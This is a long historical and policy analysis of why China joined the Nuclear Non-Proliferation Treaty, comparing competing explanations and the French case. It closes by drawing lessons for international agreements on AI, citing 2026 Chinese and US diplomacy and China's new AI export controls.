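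Officials began to debate joining the NPT in late 1987 or early 1988, so the scientists' meetings probably did not start the debate, though they could have affected its outcome. The first two ISODARCO seminars, in 1988 and 1990, dealt with general questions such as nuclear testing and deep cuts in arsenals. Many of the best-known exchanges took place after China had joined. *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, records one of them, a June 1993 meeting in Beijing between Chinese nuclear weapons experts and six Americans brought by the group.

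One report of persuasion bears directly on the NPT. The Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which designs China's warheads, supported joining the treaty. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, apparently played a key role in persuading it with his arguments about the dangers of proliferation. If the report is right, it is what Johnston's account would predict, because Garwin had nothing to offer the institute except arguments.

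But the report is second-hand, and the institute gave up very little by agreeing with Garwin. It could still design and test warheads under the NPT, and its work would be more valuable if fewer states had nuclear weapons. The same scientists had much more to lose from a test ban. Americans discussed that with them for years too, but the weapons establishment kept its reservations to the end. The scientists seem to have been easier to persuade when the restrictions fell mostly on others.

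### What officials said to foreigners

Chinese officials' private language had begun to change before China decided to join the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, a Foreign Ministry official repeated Zhao Ziyang's pledge to the American embassy in May 1989 and added that "one could even say that China opposes nuclear proliferation". Zhao's pledge had covered only China's own conduct. The official went further in a confidential conversation while China still publicly rejected the NPT, which suggests that some diplomats had accepted the aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons before they could endorse the treaty. But he was also denying that China had ever helped Pakistan's weapons programme, so he had a reason to sound firm.

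The most revealing evidence is an American embassy cable of 25 November 1992, the source for the minority view that India and Pakistan should have the same chance as the superpowers to keep the peace with nuclear weapons. The Chinese participants spoke fairly frankly at a conference that China hosted eight months after joining the NPT. Some detail is lost because the text reached Washington partly garbled.

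These participants were rejecting the norm's central belief that more nuclear states make the world more dangerous. They also went further than Beijing had in 1963, when it defended the bomb only for socialist countries. They were willing to include India, even though China did not want India to have the bomb. Their argument resembles one that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz published in 1981. Contact with foreign strategists could therefore supply arguments against the norm as well as for it.

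It is less clear what we can infer from the cable about everyone else. The people at such a conference had more exposure to international arms control than almost anyone in China, so if some of them still defended a Pakistani bomb, officials in the army or the nuclear industry who rarely met foreigners may well have been more sympathetic to it. But those who defended it were in the minority, and their frankness suggests that participants were not all reciting an official line, which makes it more likely that the others meant what they said. Someone could also think that a Pakistani deterrent would be stabilising and still believe that China should keep its promise not to help build one. The cable is evidence of what these people believed, but not of whether any of them wanted to break the treaty.

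### Could a few specialists change policy?

One objection is that there were too few specialists to influence the decision to join. The aerospace industry's research group had five members in the late 1980s, and as late as 1997 only about 15 Foreign Ministry diplomats handled arms control. That year, five years after the accession, the ministry turned their division into a full department of about 40. Much of the community's growth therefore resulted from China's commitments and cannot have caused the decision to join.

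The specialists were few, but they could still influence policy because hardly anyone else in the government understood the subject. They wrote the position papers and briefed the negotiators. They could also rise quickly, as Sha Zukang did after working in the disarmament division in the 1980s. He told Heilmann that the 1990s were "the Golden Age for arms control and disarmament". Sha says his arguments changed Beijing's position on extending the NPT in 1995. One of them, that China should not oppose friendly developing countries, is a good example of social influence, but his warning about a time limit rests on a belief about how proliferation works.

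A harder objection to answer is that China's top leaders made the decision and the specialists only supplied reasons for it. Li Peng and Jiang Zemin did not attend seminars in Geneva, and when Jiang told Kaifu that idealism could not settle practical matters, he did not sound as if he had been persuaded. The specialists had some access to the leadership through men like Qian Jiadong and Zhu Guangya and through the army's reports from Geneva, but no public document shows that any of this changed a leader's mind.

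In the late 1980s the US Defense Intelligence Agency saw little idealism in Chinese policy. Its *China's Views on Arms Control and Proliferation Issues* judged that all of Beijing's arms control priorities served its desire for influence, advanced technology, hard currency and faster modernisation, and pointed to China's recent sale of ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia. This judgement concerned the government's aims as a whole, so individual officials could have held other views.

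Published writing is weak evidence of what such officials thought. Where the state controls the journals, authors may praise a treaty because they know policy is moving towards it. The articles by Yu and Zou are somewhat stronger evidence because they appeared before the decision was public, but the internal debate had already begun. In interviews in 2000 and 2001, many Chinese specialists in Beijing said privately that non-proliferation was a contest between national interests and had nothing to do with universal norms, a view they seldom put in print.

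Interviews are also imperfect evidence. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001 and that Johnston himself acknowledged how much secrecy surrounds Chinese security policy. Readers cannot check who said what. Officials looking back also had some reason to describe a decision as principled. Still, the scepticism that specialists expressed in 2000 and 2001 was unflattering to their own field, so they were probably not just trying to please foreign researchers.

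### What held when relations soured

China's behaviour in the late 1990s offers a rough test of how far officials had accepted the nuclear norm. The United States was speeding up plans for missile defences, which Chinese officials feared would weaken China's small nuclear force and might one day protect Taiwan. In 1999 Sha warned that China might review its policies on a range of arms control issues. If Chinese officials regarded all their commitments as favours to the United States, they now had good reason to withdraw them.

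China backed away from its commitments on missile exports. Its firms increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme, including work on the medium-range Shaheen-2, despite a pledge in a joint statement with the United States in June 1998. In November 2000 Beijing promised to issue rules on missile exports in return for a waiver of American sanctions, but more shipments followed in early 2001 and Washington imposed new sanctions that September. China also lost interest in new treaties. In January 1999 its diplomats had been ready to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, but within months they were linking those talks to a treaty on weapons in space, which the United States refused to negotiate.

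China did not retreat from the NPT as it did from its missile pledges. Officials continued to say that the treaty served China's lasting interests, and American reports of Chinese contacts with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme were becoming more cautious. Few Chinese officials had ever accepted that missiles were a special danger in the way that nuclear weapons were. They saw the missile pledges as part of a bargain with Washington, and many thought American arms sales to Taiwan had already broken it. If officials had been persuaded of the NPT's value, that would explain why they stood by it during the quarrel while retreating from pledges they had made under pressure.

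The two commitments also differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. Breaking a missile pledge offended mainly the United States, whereas leaving or openly violating the NPT would have offended almost every government, including the developing countries whose support China wanted against missile defence. Pakistan had also tested nuclear weapons by then and needed help with missiles much more than with warheads. So the comparison favours the view that many officials had come to accept non-proliferation as good for China, but it cannot show that they would have kept to it if Pakistan had still needed a bomb.

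## Reputation, isolation and material interest as explanations

By the 1990s many Chinese officials probably believed that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, but a government can join a treaty without changing its beliefs. Joining the NPT required China to give up little, and staying out hurt its reputation. The sanctions of 1989 had left it diplomatically isolated, and the United States was pressing it to join. The Chinese government says it joined because the world had changed, and that its own principles stayed the same.

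Several of these explanations are probably true at once, but some of the reasons for joining in 1991 applied just as well in 1985, when China refused, so they explain less than the others.

### A treaty that cost little

Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials in 2000 and 2001, gives the fullest account of the decision in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002). According to Medeiros, officials noticed in the mid-1980s that China opposed the treaty on ideological grounds even though membership was "cost-free". Joining was therefore essentially a political decision.

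Joining the treaty would have required little beyond what China had already pledged, and it would have confirmed China's legal status as a nuclear-weapon state. A government that weighed only legal obligations and benefits should have joined, so these considerations alone do not explain why China waited.

The legal status cannot explain why China changed its mind, because the treaty had offered it since 1968. But China had less to lose by joining as Pakistan came to need less Chinese help with its bomb. That explains why China could accept the treaty from about 1988 onwards, but not why it decided to join in 1991.

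### The cost of standing apart

China cared about its reputation with both the developing countries it claimed to lead and the other nuclear powers. In an earlier article, *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, Medeiros (2001) argued that developing countries' growing support for the treaty, together with progress in superpower arms control, created the "necessary (and possibly sufficient)" conditions for China to join.

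The dates only partly support this explanation. *Rapport sur le projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité* (Cabanel, 1992), a French senator's report on France's accession, lists the parties to the treaty. About 110 of them had joined before 1980. Only 30 joined during the 1980s, many of them small island states. Most of the Third World had therefore accepted the treaty well before Beijing began to reconsider it. Fewer and fewer states remained outside the treaty with China, but if the opinion of developing countries had been enough to move Beijing, it should have done so earlier.

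The actions of the other nuclear powers fit the timing of China's decision much better. France announced on 3 June 1991 that it would join. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) pointed out the next day that this left China as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council outside the treaty. China made its own announcement less than ten weeks later.

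Medeiros relies on officials who said that the French decision affected only the timing of China's, and he rejects the conventional wisdom that it determined the outcome. The officials may have understated French influence, since governments don't like to admit that they followed another. But China had sent observers to Geneva ten months before the French announcement, so France probably hurried a decision that China was already close to making.

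### Isolation after Tiananmen

Medeiros calls China's effort to break out of its isolation after June 1989 the "proximate cause" of the decision, and says it mattered particularly to senior leaders. The 2001 article put more emphasis on international trends. The two accounts can be reconciled if those trends persuaded specialists and the army, while isolation persuaded senior leaders. But they still differ on whether China would have joined without Tiananmen. It would have if the trends were sufficient, as Medeiros thought possible in 2001.

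The best evidence for the isolation explanation is the occasion Beijing chose. Li Peng gave the news to Japan's prime minister, the first G7 leader to visit since the Tiananmen killings, and Japan was China's main aid donor. Joining the treaty was also one of the smallest concessions China could offer. Its leaders would have given up much more by releasing political prisoners or ending missile sales.

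The announcement was part of a wider effort to mend relations with China's neighbours as well as the West. The Los Angeles Times reported that on the same day China and Vietnam issued a joint communiqué calling for a political settlement in Cambodia, where they had backed opposing sides. Kaifu's spokesman said Li had described "very conscious efforts" to get on better with neighbouring countries, and had mentioned letting goods for Mongolia pass through Chinese ports.

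The timing fits this explanation less well. Isolation was at its worst in the second half of 1989 and in 1990, when China only sent observers to Geneva. China announced its decision 26 months after the killings, when Japan had already resumed lending and the White House had received China's foreign minister. Leaders who felt under siege may have needed time before they could make a concession, or the specialists may not have finished their debate. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because it then fits almost any date between 1989 and 1992.

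### American offers and threats

Some scholars credit the United States with the growth of the treaty as a whole. In *The Hegemon’s Tool Kit*, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons writes that the non-proliferation regime "needed the United States to become widespread". Bell (2023) lists persuading "recalcitrant states to sign on to the NPT" among the successes of American policy. Medeiros argues that American incentives and pressure played a significant and lasting part in changing China's policies.

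But the evidence for this is thin when it comes to the decision to join. Washington repeatedly asked China to join but offered nothing definite in return. The 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement stayed dormant for almost six years after China joined. Even Medeiros, who was looking for American influence, lists the United States mainly as a possible supplier of reactors when he describes what moved Chinese officials.

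Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller point out that the effect of sanctions is very difficult to observe because leaders anticipate them. Chinese leaders knew in the summer of 1991 that Congress was debating China's trade status, and they could see without an explicit threat that joining the treaty might help. American pressure may therefore have made the treaty more attractive, but it is hard to say by how much.

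American influence is much easier to see in China's dealings with Iran. Iran was a member of the NPT and its declared facilities were under safeguards, so the treaty allowed China to sell it reactors. The United States wanted the sales stopped anyway, and Medeiros describes what happened:

- In 1992 China called off the sale of a small heavy water reactor, just before Congress voted on whether to attach conditions to its trade status. American officials said China would cancel the deal permanently if its status was renewed as usual, but would feel free to go ahead otherwise. A Chinese nuclear official gave "technical reasons".
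- In April 1995 the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, gave his Chinese counterpart an intelligence report on Iran's attempts to buy nuclear material and equipment. That September China suspended the sale of two power reactors.
- In October 1997 China cancelled those reactors and a uranium conversion plant, and agreed to end all nuclear cooperation with Iran once two minor projects were complete. In return the United States put the 1985 agreement into effect.

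Chinese officials thought this trade was legitimate and gave it up reluctantly, knowing that this would damage relations with Iran, an important oil supplier. They are unlikely to have made such a concession on principle or because it was easy. American pressure therefore explains some of the steps China took beyond the treaty's requirements better than it explains why China joined.

### The official explanation

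A text that China Daily carried in November 2025 says that China has advocated the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons since the day it first had them. Zhu Lijiang, a Chinese professor of international law, writes in an article for CGTN that changes at home and abroad in the 1980s led China to realise that the treaty was essentially good for world peace and development.

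This account deserves more credit than it usually gets, because the timing fits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles on 8 December 1987, at about the time the debate in Beijing began. They signed the treaty on long-range weapons shortly before Li's announcement, so by then the disarmament China had demanded had begun.

American and Soviet nuclear reductions had only begun. Cabanel estimated that the 1987 INF Treaty covered just 3 to 4 per cent of the two arsenals, and the 1991 START I treaty provided for cuts of about a third. China had called for much more in the 1960s, and its help for Pakistan is hard to reconcile with the claim that its principles stayed constant. The official account is right that the world had changed, but it leaves out how much China's own position had changed.

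### What each explanation predicts

The table compares what the explanations imply about when China joined the treaty, on what terms, and how it acted afterward. It also has a row for socialization, as Johnston describes it.

| Explanation | When China should join | On what terms | How it should behave afterwards | How well this fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Once its own pledges match the treaty, from the mid-1980s | Accepts the text but avoids stricter rules | Much as before | Well on terms and conduct; does not explain the delay |
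| Reputation | When few states it cares about are still outside | In public and without reservations | Keeps visible promises and denies breaches | Well on 1991; most developing countries had joined long before |
| Isolation | Soon after June 1989 | Tells a government that can help, and hopes for relief | Loses interest once the sanctions ease | Well on the choice of Kaifu; China joined late and stayed committed |
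| US pressure | After a clear threat or offer | As part of a deal | Restrains itself where Washington insists | Poorly on joining; well on Iran |
| Official account | After real superpower disarmament | Goes on demanding more | Gives no help to any weapons programme | Well on the dates; the ring magnets count against it |
| Socialization | After officials have spent years in arms control bodies | Officials defend the treaty on its merits | Keeps its promises when this is costly | Well on the sequence; little evidence about top leaders |

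The column on terms does little to separate the explanations. Nearly all of them allow for China's joining without reservations, as it did.

China's later conduct is also imperfect evidence of its motives, because the government had limited control over its exporters. In the 1990s the agency that regulated the nuclear industry was subordinate to the state nuclear corporation that did the exporting. Medeiros reports that the same senior officials often worked for both and carried a separate business card for each. A sale like the ring magnets may therefore reflect weak control rather than bad faith. The dates are better evidence and allow two tests.

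### The debate before June 1989

Isolation after the killings in Beijing cannot explain why officials began to discuss membership, because by their account the debate started roughly a year and a half earlier. They recalled that date in interviews held more than ten years later, but Yu Zhiyong's article on the treaty, published in June 1988, also predates the killings.

Isolation could still explain when the debate ended. To judge how much difference it made, one has to guess when China would have joined without it. The treaty's members were due to decide its future at a conference in 1995, and a committee would start preparing for it in 1993. A government outside the treaty would have no vote. China therefore had a good reason to join by 1995 in any case, and Chinese specialists were already writing about the conference in 1990. If China would have joined by then anyway, Tiananmen brought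 its accession forward by about three years at most.

The 1989 crackdown may have hastened China's accession less than its subsequent isolation would suggest, or even delayed it. Zhao Ziyang, who gave the 1984 pledge in Washington and later became head of the Communist Party, lost that post in June 1989 because he opposed the crackdown. Reformers who might have supported joining also lost influence. The remaining leaders were suspicious of Western pressure and may have been slower to accept a treaty that Washington wanted them to join. No public document shows whether the crackdown did more to hasten accession or to delay it.

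### Why France joined

France is a useful comparison because it was the only other declared nuclear power outside the treaty. It faced no sanctions, yet it also announced in the summer of 1991 that it would join, and did so in 1992.

France's original objections were similar to China's, though it put them more politely. *France Signed the NPT* (1992), a short note in an archive of nuclear history, attributes France's refusal to sign to a principle of equity and a wish for an independent foreign policy. In 1968 the French representative at the UN complained that the treaty discriminated against countries without the bomb and endorsed the nuclear powers' monopoly. He said the urgent task was to get rid of the weapons.

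France also had trouble over its nuclear exports. In 1976, after planned sales to Pakistan and South Africa had drawn foreign attention, the government set up a council under the president to supervise such exports. Two years later it adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. France therefore changed its conduct well before it joined the treaty, as China did to a lesser extent with its export pledges.

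In January 1992, the French foreign minister presented *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération* (Dumas, 1992), a bill that gave the government's reasons for joining. A prominent reason was that joining would demand little of France, which already followed the treaty's rules. It would impose no additional constraints or controls and would not prevent France from testing. Dumas also cited the easing of tension between East and West, alarm about proliferation after the Gulf War, and the wishes of most states, particularly developing countries. He described joining as a step towards a common European foreign policy.

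Europe seems to have mattered a good deal in France's decision. *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), an archive's summary of a British record from 8 May 1991, says that France was choosing between joining at once and putting off the decision until 1994. France's isolation within the European Community was a concern. By then the other eleven members had all joined the treaty, with Spain the last in 1987. France's isolation was much milder than China's and had nothing to do with human rights.

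President François Mitterrand also wanted influence. He announced the decision as part of a global disarmament plan and invited the five permanent members of the Security Council to Paris to discuss limits on arms sales. A Le Monde writer quoted in the Los Angeles Times said that joining would put "no new constraint on France" but make its words on disarmament more credible. Cabanel called the accession an essentially political gesture.

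France, also a nuclear power, dropped its objection to the treaty after more than twenty years, though it was under no sanctions. Both countries made their decisions after the Cold War had ended, when the treaty had wide membership, joining required little of them, and the 1995 conference was approaching. This makes it more likely that China would have joined in the 1990s even if the army had never fired on the demonstrators. The French case also supports the view that governments dislike being the odd one out among their peers.

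The comparison is limited because France had far less to change than China. The two decisions are also not quite separate tests of the same idea, since the French announcement affected China's timing and Dumas told the French parliament that China had decided to join.

Although France and China joined the treaty for many of the same reasons, their export policies also differed soon after they announced their decisions. In September 1991 France began to require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear exports, with a narrow exception for the safety of existing plants. This ruled out new contracts with India and Pakistan, although France had a fuel supply contract with India and an agreement in principle with Pakistan. Three months later, China agreed to sell Pakistan a reactor.

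### Whether the treaty changes what states do

If China and France both changed their conduct before joining, the treaty may have had little effect on either. Researchers have long argued about whether the NPT restrains states in general. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two camps. Pessimists such as Richard Betts argue that states join because they don't want nuclear weapons, so membership only screens out those that do rather than causing restraint. Optimists answer that inspections make cheating easier to detect, and that a treaty strengthens domestic groups that benefit from compliance, such as nuclear power plant operators.

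Treaty members build fewer bombs than non-members, but that would also be true if the treaty attracted only countries that had no interest in them, so a simple comparison cannot show whether the treaty itself reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to get around this problem. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, 6 found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

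A better study, published by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures. Non-members had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members 1.14 per cent. If those risks stayed constant, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb within ten years, compared with about one in nine members.

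This is good but not conclusive evidence that the treaty restrains some countries. Governments that want a bomb hide the fact, so two countries that look alike in the data may have had different intentions. CSIS notes that these hidden differences would have to be large to reverse the result.

This research measures whether membership keeps countries from seeking the bomb. China already had one, and the main concern was what it supplied to other countries, which none of the research measures. The optimists' best argument also does not apply to China, because the treaty has no inspections to check whether a nuclear-weapon state is helping another country. Their point about domestic interests fits somewhat better, because membership gave the Foreign Ministry a legal argument to use against the nuclear industry. However, the ministry seems to have gained its role in reviewing exports before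 China joined.

From the public record, the treaty seems mostly to have screened China, which joined once it no longer needed to do the main thing the treaty prohibited. The clearest improvements afterwards, the pledge of May 1996 and the export laws of 1997 and 1998, followed American threats and offers. The treaty may still have helped, since it is easier to press a government to keep a promise it has made to everyone than to accept a foreign demand.

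Research on trade offers some support for the material-interest explanation. In *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, Lupu (2016) found that trade was the clearest and most consistent predictor of which universal treaties states prefer. China fits this pattern, since its trade grew quickly in the 1980s. France fits less well, because it was a major trading country throughout the 23 years it refused to join the treaty.

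A treaty that only screens states can still be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that other governments can learn what a state wants by looking at its memberships together. China joined the NPT and the Zangger Committee, which both allowed its reactor sales to Pakistan, years before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which did not. Other governments could reasonably infer that China would accept limits on nuclear exports but would try to keep its trade with Pakistan.

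## What the case suggests for agreements on AI

China eventually joined a treaty it had called a fraud, and it kept its reactor trade with Pakistan. Researchers who want international limits on artificial intelligence often use the NPT as a model. China's change of mind looks like an encouraging precedent, but the comparison is loose because no AI treaty exists for China to refuse or join. China is also one of the two leading developers of AI, whereas in 1968 it was a poor country with a small arsenal.

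### What researchers take from the NPT

Most recent comparisons are about the treaty's design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the IAEA, along with the chemical weapons treaty and its inspectorate, as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules, because they combine legal duties with inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes an international AI agency for monitoring and a "Secure Chips Agreement" to control the spread of the most advanced AI chips.

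The chip proposal builds on the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, mainly against China, so China would start on the restricted side of such a treaty. The NPT favoured China even while China was denouncing it, and China's accession is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat an agreement on chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty, partly modelled on the NPT, to keep AI far more capable than humans from being built too early. Only members could own or operate the chips and factories that might lead to such a system. The drafters argue that a single superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons. The NPT survived for more than two decades with China outside it, but by their reasoning an AI treaty could not safely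 wait that long for a country with China's resources to join.

The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. Their argument may explain why Washington and Moscow wrote the treaty, but not why China, which was much weaker than either, later joined it. The review also mentions the objection that a "club" of advanced states would deepen global inequality, which was roughly China's complaint about the NPT in 1968.

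None of these arguments draws on China's accession. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay on nuclear lessons for AI, comes closest by noting that China and France at first declined to join the treaty. The four lessons tested below are therefore inferred from the historical record, not taken from this literature.

### China's AI diplomacy in 2026

In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, China issued a thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). In it, China describes AI as "an international public good", names the UN as the main channel for governing it and asks governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Most of the points are about development, such as data centres, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, proposes risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats and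 better emergency response. The plan does not limit what anyone may build or provide for inspections.

Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that governments should agree on a global framework "as soon as possible", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. China also proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, less than a year later. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders.

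UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of earlier Chinese proposals. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out that WAICO is outside the UN system, which is awkward for China, whose government calls the UN the main channel.

China still complains about monopoly. In June 2026 Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" and called for a "non-discriminatory" environment (Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026)). In August, after a report that Washington would stop members of its AI partnership from joining duplicative initiatives, another spokesperson said China opposed "camp-based confrontation" (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). China made a similar complaint about nuclear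 weapons in 1968, but it was then rejecting a particular treaty. It now says it wants common rules, and it objects to being shut out of technology and of the groups that control it.

China has been willing to deal directly with the United States on AI. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). When a reporter suggested that this was closer to the American approach than to China's, the Foreign Ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel (俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Russia's Sputnik agency).

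Xi met President Donald Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

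On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, with human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). There was no sign of a Chinese reply in the first days of December. Earlier in November Mao had said that British accusations of Chinese hacking would damage Britain's credibility on AI safety, and that new rules on AI and cybersecurity should come from the UN (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)). China may therefore object to the G20 as the forum, but it would find it harder to object to human control, which Xi had asked for eleven days before Burnham's proposal.

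### Refusals that did not last

What a government would have to give up to join the NPT was a much better guide to its eventual choice than what it said about the treaty. The People's Daily's coverage in 1968 suggested that China would never join, but it did so in 1992. This reversal was not unusual. The essay in Bunk names eight governments that stayed out at first, and five of them later joined (China, France, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa). The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, would have to give up nuclear weapons to become members, which only South Africa has done among the eight.

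China has already changed its position on one small AI question. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 governments present promised to keep humans in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that China did not sign. Two months later, China reached an agreement with the United States on AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on that agreement. Beijing may have preferred to make this promise to Washington as an equal. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that China wants an equal seat when governments set AI standards. China probably gave up little by making the promise, because there is no sign that it wanted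 to let AI launch its missiles.

The NPT's cutoff date made China's privileged status permanent, and an AI treaty could not easily offer China the same. A similar date for AI would secure little, because leading models are out of date within months. Governments could instead freeze AI at an agreed level of capability, but China would fear that this made an American lead permanent. Joining would then be a real sacrifice for China, as it would be for India or Pakistan under the NPT.

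### Restraint by the leading powers

Chinese officials said that American and Soviet arms control helped them accept the NPT. This suggests that American restraint on AI would make it easier for China to accept limits.

A call for such restraint in 2026 got a poor reception. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, asked companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (People's Daily Online's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). According to Lim, Amodei had also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, so Beijing had some reason to suspect his motives. The next day Guo was milder, calling for stronger safeguards to prevent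 AI "from getting out of control" and citing a new edition of China's AI safety framework (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)).

Amodei's call for restraint was a weak test of the lesson because he made it as the head of a company. In 1987 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that committed them to destroy or cut weapons, and other countries could read the terms. The US government has offered nothing comparable on AI.

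China's demands have also changed. In the 1960s it asked the superpowers to disarm, but its main grievance over AI is American controls on chips and companies. Chinese participants at the 2026 Shanghai conference said that removing Chinese firms from US blacklists would be the most welcome goodwill gesture, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Several argued that a shortage of computing power leaves Chinese companies less of it for safety testing. That argument serves their interests, but it may be true. Easing the controls, the American concession most likely to win China over, might also speed up Chinese AI, whereas the superpowers' nuclear cuts added nothing to China's arsenal.

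In the 1980s China could also wait for others to act first, because it had few warheads and the NPT would not limit them. As a leading AI developer, it would have to restrain itself at the same time as the United States. Its position in AI is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1965, which helped write the treaty, than to its own in 1968. Even the Soviet comparison makes an AI agreement look too easy, because Moscow and Washington wrote rules mostly for other countries, whereas a limit on the most advanced AI would mainly restrict China and the United States, the two countries that would do most to write it.

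### Experts and inspections

Foreign meetings in the 1980s gave China a small group of arms control specialists, who probably made accession easier. This suggests that contacts between AI specialists are worth having well before there is a treaty to discuss.

Official contacts on AI are still thin. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and their September 2026 dialogue took place within trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Similarly, in the 1980s people from the nuclear industry negotiated with Washington, and the Foreign Ministry's disarmament experts took no part. In mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff the new incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

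A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, was more specific (华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). It drew on conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and a central participant in unofficial US-China talks. It called on the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. China refused in 1985 to sign an American summary of its nuclear promises, so it is mildly encouraging that a state-linked outlet is publicly asking for definite obligations, though the outlet does not speak for the negotiators.

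Inspections would be a harder subject for these experts than anything in the NPT, which required none in China. The country's weapons designers reportedly supported the treaty but were much warier of a test ban that would restrict their own work. Limits on AI development would probably require outsiders to check Chinese data centres or chips. Schwab's *Arms control trigger mechanisms* describes AI as lacking adequate physical inspectability. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

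The test ban is therefore a closer precedent than the NPT. It is also less encouraging, because China signed it in 1996 but has still not ratified it.

### Export controls before a treaty

With nuclear goods, China made promises first, then joined the treaty, then wrote export laws. Its state nuclear company sold ring magnets to Pakistan after China joined the treaty but before it wrote the laws. With AI, China has started writing export rules before any treaty exists.

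On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would prohibit or restrict. 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), the official notice on Xinhua's website, says that 23 of the 40 additions are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters had to start registering sales of the listed technologies immediately, giving the buyer, the destination and the intended use.

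China's commerce ministry would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, according to a Xinhua report, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). The ministry explained that such technology could endanger China and other countries if non-state groups or malicious actors obtained it, and said that AI must always remain under human control. It also called for cooperation against the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control. Its word for "spreading", *kuosan*, also appears in the Chinese name of the NPT, although it is an ordinary word too.

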